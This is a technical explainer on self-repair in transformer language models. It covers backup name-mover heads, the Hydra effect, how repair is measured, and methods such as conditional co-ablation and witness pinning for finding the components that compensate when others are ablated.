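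A head's INT doesn't show which head is its partner, because it sums up the head's relationship with everything else in the model. The four backups that behave like name movers have a negative INT, as expected of backups, but for three of them, ablating the name movers changes their effect by at most 0.02. Head 10.2, whose effect grows sixfold when the name movers are ablated, has an INT of only −0.07. Finding out which heads compensate for which requires ablating the suspected primary components and measuring the others again.

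INT also depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size is at most the product of three quantities: how much the head's output differs between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses the head differs, and how sharply the response of the rest of the model curves. If the prompts are nearly the same, INT must be small even in a model with many backups. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between NIE and PIE is 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and 0.51 when it uses three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names is 0.15. Close agreement between noising and denoising is therefore weak evidence that heads act separately unless the prompts differ in the information under study.

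For a group of heads, the same approach splits the joint effect into three parts: what each head supplies alone, how that changes when the rest of the model has the right information, and how the heads in the group affect one another's ablation:

joint effect = sum of PIEs + sum of INTs + sum of interactions within the group

The first two sums together give the single effects. The last sum is the total interaction, which has 2,036 terms for 11 heads. The joint ablation gives this total in one extra run, but positive terms from backups and negative terms from chains can cancel. If the total is close to zero, the experimenter should repeat the comparison on smaller groups before concluding that the components act separately. One such group is the name movers with the backups, and another is the S-inhibition heads with the heads that feed them.

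## What the remaining components do after a removal

In the IOI task, ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, although those heads contribute about 2.5 to it. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly each group of heads in GPT-2 small writes in favour of the correct name before and after the removal, to see what compensates for the loss.

| Heads | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
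|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups supply only about half of the recovery. The rest comes from heads whose combined output counted against the correct name in the intact model and counts slightly towards it after the removal. These heads include the two negative name movers, so part of the self-repair probably comes from components subtracting less rather than adding more. A dispute in 2026 was about whether ablation ever brings in a component that wasn't already responding to the one removed.

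### Measuring repair

The direct effect of a head on a token's logit is the part that the head's own output adds, with every other component's output held fixed. An experimenter can calculate it without ablating anything, by sending that one term of the running sum through the final matrix. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the head and lets everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define repair as the gap between the two:

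repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the three-component model from earlier, A writes 3 and removing it lowers the output by 1, so the repair is 2, all of it from B.

The total loss can also be larger than the direct loss, because ablation deprives later components of input they need. When this happens after ablating a head that supported the answer, the repair is negative, and Rushing and Nanda call it breakage. The formula gives only the net result. If breakage lowers the later components' contribution by 0.4 and compensation raises it by 0.7, the measured repair is 0.3.

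### From whole layers to single heads

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave self-repair its best-known name in *The Hydra Effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's entire attention output with outputs from other prompts, then recalculated every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer.

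In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLPs lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues also report that, at layer 23 of 32, the direct loss on a prompt explains 92% of the variance in the size of the response. This figure does not measure how much of the loss is recovered. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from MLPs that reduced their opposition. The compensation was therefore most regular at a layer where hardly any other attention layer grew in importance, although the name "Hydra" suggests such growth.

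Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text rather than factual prompts, and single heads rather than whole layers. They replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B in turn, over a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other model families. Because most heads matter on few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the remaining components compensated for the removal, but usually only in part.

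Repair varied widely between tokens, which the averages do not show. It was sometimes far smaller than a head's direct effect and sometimes larger, and when it was larger, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Such overcorrection can also make a cumulative curve rise, particularly when the experimenter averages over few prompts. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, the direct effect did not clearly correlate with the loss from ablation. No fixed correction, such as multiplying each single-component ablation effect by a constant, would recover the direct effects.

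### How the loss gets smaller

Some repair requires no change in any component's output. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the final sum usually makes that sum smaller, so after the final normalisation everything left counts for more. If no attention or MLP layer comes after the head, the result is:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S is the size of the sum before the ablation and S′ is its size afterward. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the ablated head contributes 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in size offsets 38% of the loss.

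Rushing and Nanda compared replacement values for one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the sum shrank 91% of the time with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even where the head had supported it.

Their summary figure for normalisation is around 30%, which they calculated as a share of the head's direct effect but elsewhere describe as a share of the repair. If repair makes up for 60% of the direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair. They also limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, and they regard the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement. In the IOI task, Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the divisors frozen at their intact values. The backups kept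 about 80% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling explains only a small part of that growth.

The late MLPs in Chinchilla are an example of a second mechanism, erasure. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If the experimenter ablates P, N no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the formula gives a repair of 0.7.

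Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens where one head in Llama-7B mattered most, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons differ between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. Choosing the largest of several thousand changes on each token makes the response look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that around 40% of the neurons change slightly, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel out.

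An attention head can do the same job as an erasing neuron. McDougall and colleagues (2023) found that negative name mover 10.7, a head in GPT-2 small, suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting, which they call copy suppression. When the name movers are off, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so 10.7 suppresses it less and the logit difference falls by less than it otherwise would. Rushing and Nanda consider this a partial explanation of the backup behaviour in the IOI task.

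The remaining possibility is that a later head does the removed head's task. Rushing and Nanda speculate that early layers write a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs to be done. The first head able to do the task would then do it and write a signal that it is complete. If that head were removed, the original signal would still be present when a later head with the same ability reads the residual stream, so the later head would do the task.

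The backup name movers copied names in other kinds of text, and they also began copying in the IOI task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But this input lacks everything that the layers between the name movers and the backups would have added, so the test can't show that a completion signal had kept the backups from copying. Other components don't seem to compensate in this way when previous token or induction heads are removed, so the explanation probably covers only some tasks.

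| Mechanism | Responding component before the removal | After the removal | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Any | Writes the same output, which counts for more | Freeze the divisor at its intact value, and the repair should disappear |
| Erasure or copy suppression | Opposes the answer | Opposes it less | Ablate the responding component too, and the score should fall no further |
| Takeover | Contributes little | Supports the answer | Ablate the responding component too, and the score should fall again |

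### The argument that ablation recruits nothing

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that in most of these cases, the components that seem to compensate are already responding to the ablated component in the intact model. On this view, ablation changes the input to that response and doesn't switch anything on.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

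Instead of switching the core off, they varied the strength of its signal. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement. They set the activation to:

m + dose × (a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. At 0, its activation is the same for both statements, so it carries no information about which is true. At −1, the neuron has the activation it would normally have for the partner statement.

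Every replacement value corresponds to some dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Replacing the activation with 3 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 3)/(4 − 3) = −3. An experimenter who uses zero ablation to delete the signal therefore replaces it with a signal for "false" three times as strong as the one the false statement produces.

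At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later parts of the network supported the correct verdict. Most of these parts, which they call directions, were single MLP neurons, and the others were pieces of an attention head or MLP layer. To measure a direction's support, they gave it the activation it had on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded the loss in score. They found that the support E lies close to a straight line:

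E = own + γ × dose

The term "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and supports the verdict less as the signal fades. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the signal fades.

In Mistral-7B, one neuron has an "own" term of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40, so its support on the line is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about zero at −1. After the core's signal is removed, the neuron's support for the correct verdict is still negative, but about half as strong. Someone who looked only at the change would record a gain of 0.40 and might call the neuron a backup.

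Of the 81 directions later than the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. The original models, before instruction tuning, showed the same kind of response.

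They repeated the test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and a pair of prompts with the names swapped. Ten other heads in Wang and colleagues' account are in layers 10 and 11, which come after the core, so they can respond to it. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. The slope was −0.89 for copy-suppression head 10.7 and −0.13 for the strongest backup, 11.2. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 had no measurable slope.

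The tenth head was the other negative name mover, 11.10, whose support fell and then rose as the dose changed. It responded to the core largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues treated 10.7 as part of the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight, and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27.

### Removing the name movers by degrees

Gong and colleagues instead describe the backups as dormant heads that become active when the name movers fail. In an experiment that bears on both accounts, they scaled down the output of the three name movers in steps and ablated other heads at each step.

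| Share of name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Size of backups' output, relative to intact | Loss from ablating a backup | Loss from ablating a random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

A backup's effect grows by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, including the first, so the backups respond from the first reduction in the name movers' output, not just once most of it is gone. Each quarter of that output directly contributes about 0.63 to the logit difference, but removing the first quarter lowers the difference by only 0.08, so the rest of the model is already making up for nearly nine tenths of the loss.

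This fits a response that is always present and proportional to the loss. Ablating one backup in the intact model already causes a drop of 0.047, nearly half of the final effect, which doesn't fit the idea that the backups oppose the answer or that they are completely dormant.

However, the near-equal steps are weaker evidence than they look, because the table shows averages over heads and prompts. If each backup switched on abruptly, but at a different point on each prompt, the average could still rise smoothly.

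Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response contributes to the repair. With the name movers off, they held the eight backups at their intact outputs to keep them from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.37). The backups' response therefore seems to produce part of the repair. This result is expected under both accounts, because holding a head's output fixed prevents a standing response as well as a new one.

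### Testing the dispute

The backup and counterweight accounts can describe the same component. In the three-component model, B contributes 0 when A is on and 2 when A is off. If B's contribution changes evenly in between, its contribution is E = 2 − 2 × dose. B is then both a perfectly dormant backup and a counterweight with an "own" term of 2 and a slope of −2.

In Ahmad and colleagues' results, another Mistral neuron is a nearly exact case. Its "own" term is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. Ablating it alone would make it look irrelevant. By their published fits, roughly a third of the 52 counterweights support the correct verdict at a dose of 0, though most of these have very small effects. A "counterweight" therefore moves against the core but doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer.

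How a compensating component responds to a small loss of signal is still disputed. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, it responds immediately and in proportion to the loss, but if ablation recruits the component, it should respond little until the loss is large. Their evidence favours a proportional response, but it has several limits.

They chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Another selection could give a very different ratio of counterweights to relays. The selected counterweights also restored only about 6% to 11% of the lost verdict in three of the four models, so the law may not describe most of what the network does after the ablation.

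The straight line is an approximation. A simple curve through the three doses used for fitting predicted the extra doses between them better than the line did. When Ahmad and colleagues left out one dose at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 9% of a direction's range for the inner doses but 18% for the intact model. They attribute the larger error to extrapolation, since the prediction at −1 was almost as poor. Even so, the prediction was worst at the intact end, where the two accounts differ.

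Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds. Ordinary ablation often produces doses outside the range from −1 to +1. In the IOI task, replacing name mover 9.6 with its mean does this on 40% of the prompt pairs. The law doesn't yet cover those cases, although they are part of the evidence for self-repair it is meant to explain.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure, because exchanging one natural activation for another, as Ahmad and colleagues did, needn't shrink the final sum, whereas deleting a component usually does. They don't extend their result to deletion, and their evidence comes from only two tasks, each with two possible answers.

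They say that a component with almost no coupling to the core in the intact model that becomes active under ablation would prove them wrong. Backup head 10.6 is a candidate. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were off, while Ahmad and colleagues measured no reliable slope for it. The third name mover, 10.0, was on in one experiment and off in the other, but it can't explain the difference because it is in the same layer as 10.6.

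The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero and measured what 10.6 wrote, while Ahmad and colleagues exchanged names and measured its total effect. When Ahmad and colleagues used different reference activations, they found that all ten heads, including 10.6, responded reliably.

A better test would scale heads 9.6 and 9.9 down by a few percent at a time and record the effect of head 10.6 on each prompt separately. If 10.6 has a standing response, its effect should change from the first step, whereas if it is recruited, its effect should stay flat and then jump. The prompts need to be measured separately because jumps at different points could average into a line.

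### Replacements that aren't enough

Compensation can be easy to detect even when it fails to preserve the behaviour. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, studied attention heads that copy information out of a long text. They hid a sentence containing a random identifier in a document and asked the model to repeat the identifier. They counted a head as a retrieval head for an output token if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched that output token.

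In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads met this definition at any one token, but 238 did so at least once. Lin and colleagues ran the model once to find the active heads for each token, then masked some of them and generated the token again. As they masked more heads, others began to meet the definition. When they masked five or more, the replacements included between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 heads that retrieve most often in general. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 heads.

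The fall probably exaggerates how much copying the model had lost, because an answer counted as correct only if the whole identifier matched. If an identifier takes 20 tokens and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it reproduces the whole string only 36% of the time. The replacements couldn't preserve exact copying, but the model may still have copied many of the tokens.

This experiment also cannot settle whether the replacements were new. The definition is all or nothing, so a head that gradually shifts its attention will seem to switch on when the right token first gets more of its attention than any other token. Plotting the head's attention to that token against the number of masked heads would show whether the change was gradual.

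### What this means for the word "redundant"

The erasure example and a simple backup can produce the same measured repair but leave the model in very different states. In both columns below, P contributes 1 towards the answer. The other component is either the neuron N, which subtracts 0.7 while P is on, or a backup that adds 0.7 when P is off.

| | Erasing partner | Backup partner |
|---|---|---|
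| Intact score | 0.3 | 1 |
| Score with P off | 0 | 0.7 |
| Score with only the partner off | 1 | 1 |
| Score with both off | 0 | 0 |
| Repair after removing P | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interaction between P and the partner | +0.7 | +0.7 |

P's direct effect is 1 and its single effect is 0.3 in both cases. With a backup, the model keeps 70% of the behaviour, and P is largely redundant while the backup is on. With an erasing partner, the model loses all of the behaviour because nothing else supplies what P supplied. P isn't redundant at all in that case, although the formula implies that the network repaired 70% of the loss.

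A component called a counterweight can fall into either case, depending on the sign of its "own" term. If the term is positive, the component supports the answer when the core's signal is gone, and the core is partly redundant in the ordinary sense. If the term is negative, as for the first Mistral neuron, the component still opposes the answer, but less strongly. Normalisation doesn't justify the word "counterweight" either, since it increases the weight of whatever remains without replacing the missing information.

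Ablating the partner after P shows which of the two columns applies, because the score falls again only if the partner was supplying the answer. For the IOI backups, this second ablation lowers the score by a further 1.02, so those heads supply the correct name when the name movers are ablated. That justifies calling the name movers partly redundant in the intact model, whether or not the backups were already responding to them.

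## Finding backup components

Ablating two components together can show whether one backs up the other, but the experimenter first has to know which two to ablate. An unfamiliar model may have hundreds of candidates, and the scores usually used to identify important components are poor at identifying backups.

### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose a model's score is:

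score = p + (1 − p) × b

Here p is 1 when the primary component is on and 0 when it is off, and b is defined the same way for the backup. A third component, n, is as active as the other two, but nothing later in the model uses its output.

| Ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup b | 1 |
| Irrelevant component n | 1 |
| Primary and n | 1 |
| Primary and b | 0 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, and ablating either one changes nothing. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − p, which is 0 while the primary is on, so a small change in b also has no effect. Any score based only on a component's own activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone is therefore the same for b and n. They differ in the last two rows of the table, and both of those measurements require ablating the primary.

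Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that when a behaviour has several possible causes, the problem affects any method that intervenes on one component at a time.

Denoising partly avoids the problem, because it restores one head in a run where all the others have the wrong information. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads on the IOI task by denoising and by single effect, and compared the results. Denoising put the three name movers 1st, 2nd and 3rd, and the four backups that behave like name movers between 4th and 12th. Ranking by single effect put the name movers 10th, 12th and 142nd, and the same four backups between 15th and 128th. Denoising shows which heads can supply the name, but not which of them normally do so and which take over when others fail.

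### Knocking out a whole group

Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups by repeating their search for name movers with the known ones turned off. To isolate each head's direct effect, they replaced its output with its output on a prompt about other people and held every other attention head at its usual output. They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

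This worked because they already knew the three name movers did the same job. Without such a group to start from, there are far too many possible knockouts to try them all.

They also proposed a test for whether a circuit (the set of components that supposedly performs the task) has missed any backups. The experimenter ablates some of the circuit's heads, once in the full model and once in the circuit alone. If the full model does much better, something outside the circuit is compensating. They call a circuit complete if the two scores stay close no matter which of its heads are ablated.

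A circuit can reproduce the intact score without being complete. When Wang and colleagues left out the backups and the negative name movers, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for their 26-head circuit. But the smaller circuit failed when they ablated whole groups of heads. The larger one passed that test, but a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference. The list of eight backups is therefore probably incomplete.

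### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues generalized the group knockout into a procedure called conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The experimenter chooses a primary set of heads whose backups they want to find and treats every other head as a candidate backup.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
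4. With the primary set still off, ablate each candidate as well and measure how far the logits move from those in step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the effect in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

The subtraction removes the effect a head already had in the intact model. In the three-component model from earlier, ablating B changes the score by 0 while A is on and by 2 once A is off. Ablating N changes it by 1 either way. N matters more than B in the intact model, but only B's effect grows when A is ablated.

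Gong and colleagues measure size as the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. The measure doesn't use a correct answer, so the prompts need no labels. It also ignores direction, so a head that becomes more harmful can score as highly as one that becomes more helpful.

With three name movers as the primary set, GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads, so the procedure requires 283 evaluations (2 × 141 + 1) in addition to the intact run. On one GPU with 48 prompts, the procedure took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

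Gong and colleagues tested how well different rankings recover the eight documented backups. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Heads ranked by | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of effect | Name movers off | 0.758 |
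| Growth in effect (CoAx) | Both | 0.941 |
| Effect with name movers off divided by intact effect | Both | 0.984 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | Both | 0.971 |
| How closely output size varies with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | Intact | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. A gradient-based score also rises to 0.938 when the experimenter subtracts its value in the intact model from its value with the name movers turned off.

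The scores in the last two rows come from the intact model, but they don't contradict the proof because they use information it leaves out. One clue is how a head's output varies with the name movers' outputs, and the other is which word the head attends to. Both are useful, but neither shows that a head does anything when the name movers fail. The first also requires a primary set, as CoAx does, and the second requires knowing what a backup for this task should look like.

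A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can also have mistakes at the top, where an experimenter will look first. Only four of the eight documented backups are in the CoAx top eight, and six are in the top 20. Dividing the effects instead of subtracting them puts all eight in the top 20, possibly because subtraction favours heads that were already important. Variance grows with the square of the change, so a head whose effect grows from 1 to 1.5 scores 1.25, while one whose effect grows from 0 to 1 scores only 1. Division can instead favour heads with a tiny intact effect, because dividing by a tiny number makes the ratio enormous.

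### How much the CoAx results show

The ranking depends on removing the right group. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how much they changed the model's predictions. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the ROC-AUC for the documented backups fell to about 0.40, so the backups don't simply respond to any disturbance of that size. Adding four unrelated heads to the true primary set lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74, while using only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94, so it seems safer to leave out a doubtful head than to include it.

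All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, so a ranking could do well just by favouring late heads. When Gong and colleagues considered only those layers, CoAx still reached 0.909.

The labels are a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by removing the name movers and looking at what remained, so a method that also removes the name movers has an advantage. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact model. They selected heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it, but contribute little. Three of the five heads they found were on the original list, and CoAx reached 0.983 on this new list. The two new heads, 11.1 and 11.6, may be backups that Wang and colleagues missed.

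Adding the top eight CoAx heads also made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers with only the circuit's heads on, then compared the fall in logit difference with the fall in the full model. The two falls differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.24 with the CoAx heads added. Adding the documented backups instead reduced the gap only to 0.30. The smallest gap, 0.18, came from adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal, only one of which is a documented backup. A small gap therefore doesn't establish that the added heads are backups.

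In another test, they ablated the name movers together with the CoAx eight and compared the result with ablating the name movers and the documented eight. They describe the match as close, but the logit differences on each prompt were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads, and the documented ablation lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 in total. The match was better over the model's full predictions, where the KL divergence was 0.17 for the CoAx heads and 0.47 for random ones.

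Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, for which no list of backups exists. They gave the models random sequences of words that repeat, and used the four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, as the primary set. They then ablated ten more heads and measured the total damage. Ablating the heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than ablating random heads in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

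This is weak evidence that the chosen heads are backups. Removing the heads ranked highest by single effect did more damage than removing CoAx's choices in three of the eight models, and removing those ranked highest by the best intact gradient score did slightly more on average (6.9 times the random damage, against 6.7 for CoAx). Damage is also a poor way to identify backups. Gong and colleagues point this out for the IOI task, where the selections that hurt accuracy most were the furthest from the documented knockout.

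A more direct test ablated the primary set, then fixed one head at a time at its output from the intact model and measured how much further performance fell. CoAx scores agreed with this measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, across four kinds of primary set, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

CoAx can't choose the primary set, which matters because a primary component with good backups also has a small effect when ablated alone. In Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues' experiment, ablating name mover 9.6 alone even raises the logit difference. Denoising or direct contributions would be a better way to choose the primary set, since both rank the name movers near the top.

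With few components, an experimenter can avoid the choice by ablating every pair. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues did this for the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two. Each layer therefore partly compensates for the loss of the other, although earlier work had described these layers mainly as a chain. Four layers form only six pairs, while GPT-2 small's attention heads form 10,296. A pairwise search can also miss a head that responds only when a larger group is ablated.

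### Holding the backups still

An experimenter can stop a backup from responding instead of removing it. This idea comes from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the break, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts and keeps the other from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) distinguishes it from overdetermination, in which both causes act, as when two fatal shots hit at once. In either case, removing only one cause doesn't change the outcome. A dormant backup is like Billy's rock, while two heads that always copy the name are more like the two shots.

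Joseph Halpern's theory of causation deals with preemption by holding part of the situation fixed. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw makes a difference. Halpern calls the facts held fixed "witnesses".

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this to language models. They ablate a set of components and pin some later components, the witnesses, to the outputs they had in the intact run:

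pinned effect = intact score − score with the set off and the witnesses held

In the three-component model, ablating A lowers the score from 2 to 1 because B takes over. If the experimenter ablates A while holding B at its intact output of 0, the score falls to −1. A's measured effect is then 3, which equals its contribution.

Since nobody knows in advance which components to pin, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues draw many sets of components to ablate and many sets of witnesses, then average the results to get what they call the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). In the IOI task, WISE reverses the order of the two groups of heads.

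| Heads ablated | Loss with nothing pinned | Loss averaged over witness sets |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Pinning raises the name movers' effect about eightfold but slightly lowers the backups'. The first column also suggests that the backups are quite active as a group, since ablating them has an effect of 0.74 while the name movers are still on.

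The unpinned effect measures how much worse the model gets without a component when the rest of the model can change in response. The pinned effect measures how much worse it would get if the witnesses couldn't change. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the unpinned effect, because the rest of a real model will change in response. The pinned effect is better for working out which components normally produce the behaviour.

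Pinning also blocks responses unrelated to backup. An S-inhibition head helps by steering the attention of the name movers, so ablating it should do very little when the name movers are pinned. An experimenter who pinned every later head would conclude that most of the IOI chain was irrelevant.

A large gap between the pinned and unpinned effects shows that something compensates for a component, but doesn't identify the backup. To find it, the experimenter can ablate the primary set and pin one candidate at a time, as Gong and colleagues did in their test of repair. Pinning a candidate removes only its response to the ablation, while ablating it removes its whole contribution. Suppose a backup contributes 0.5 to the score when the primary is on and 2 when the primary is off. With the primary off, pinning the backup lowers the score by 1.5, while ablating it lowers the score by 2.

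### Learning which sets to ablate

Averaging over enough random sets takes too many runs in a large model. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head a number that controls how likely the head is to enter a set, and all the numbers start equal. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Add random noise to every head's number and select the k highest.
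2. Replace the selected heads' outputs with those from an alternative prompt, pin any witnesses, and measure the loss in logit difference.
3. Use the gradient of that loss to raise the numbers of heads that make it larger.

The set size k shrinks during training, going from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 for GPT-2 small. A large set can include both a primary component and its backups, which exposes an effect that neither would show alone. The smaller sets then help separate the members. The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded during training, with a limit on how much any single step can count.

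Training time depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes to measure every head's single effect. In the two smaller models, training was 2 to 8 times slower than measuring single effects.

Shrinking sets gave better rankings than training on single heads in all three models that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tried. Pinning helped less consistently, and pinning every eligible witness made the rankings worse on all three evaluation measures in GPT-2 and Llama and on two of the three in Qwen3. Their recommended settings pin nothing in any of the models. Most of JuntaLearner's gain from interactions therefore comes from ablating components together. These settings still scored only about as well as single effects on average, although they did better in Llama.

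JuntaLearner also doesn't label backups. It ranks primaries and backups in one list, so an experimenter still has to ablate one group and remeasure the other to tell them apart.

### Which IOI heads are backups?

Most of these methods treat the eight heads on Wang and colleagues' list as the right answer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues checked the list by measuring each head's effect with the name movers on and off. The last two columns show how much the effect grew.

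| Head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Effect in the intact model | Growth with 9.9 off | Growth with all three name movers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Favours "John" | −0.36 | +0.01 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes against it | 0.34 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
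| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | +0.05 | −0.02 |

About four fifths of the total growth comes from heads 11.2 and 10.2, and hardly any comes from three of the four heads that most resemble name movers. Head 11.2 works against the answer in the intact model and supports it after the removal. A pairwise search would also miss this head, because ablating 9.9 alone barely affects it.

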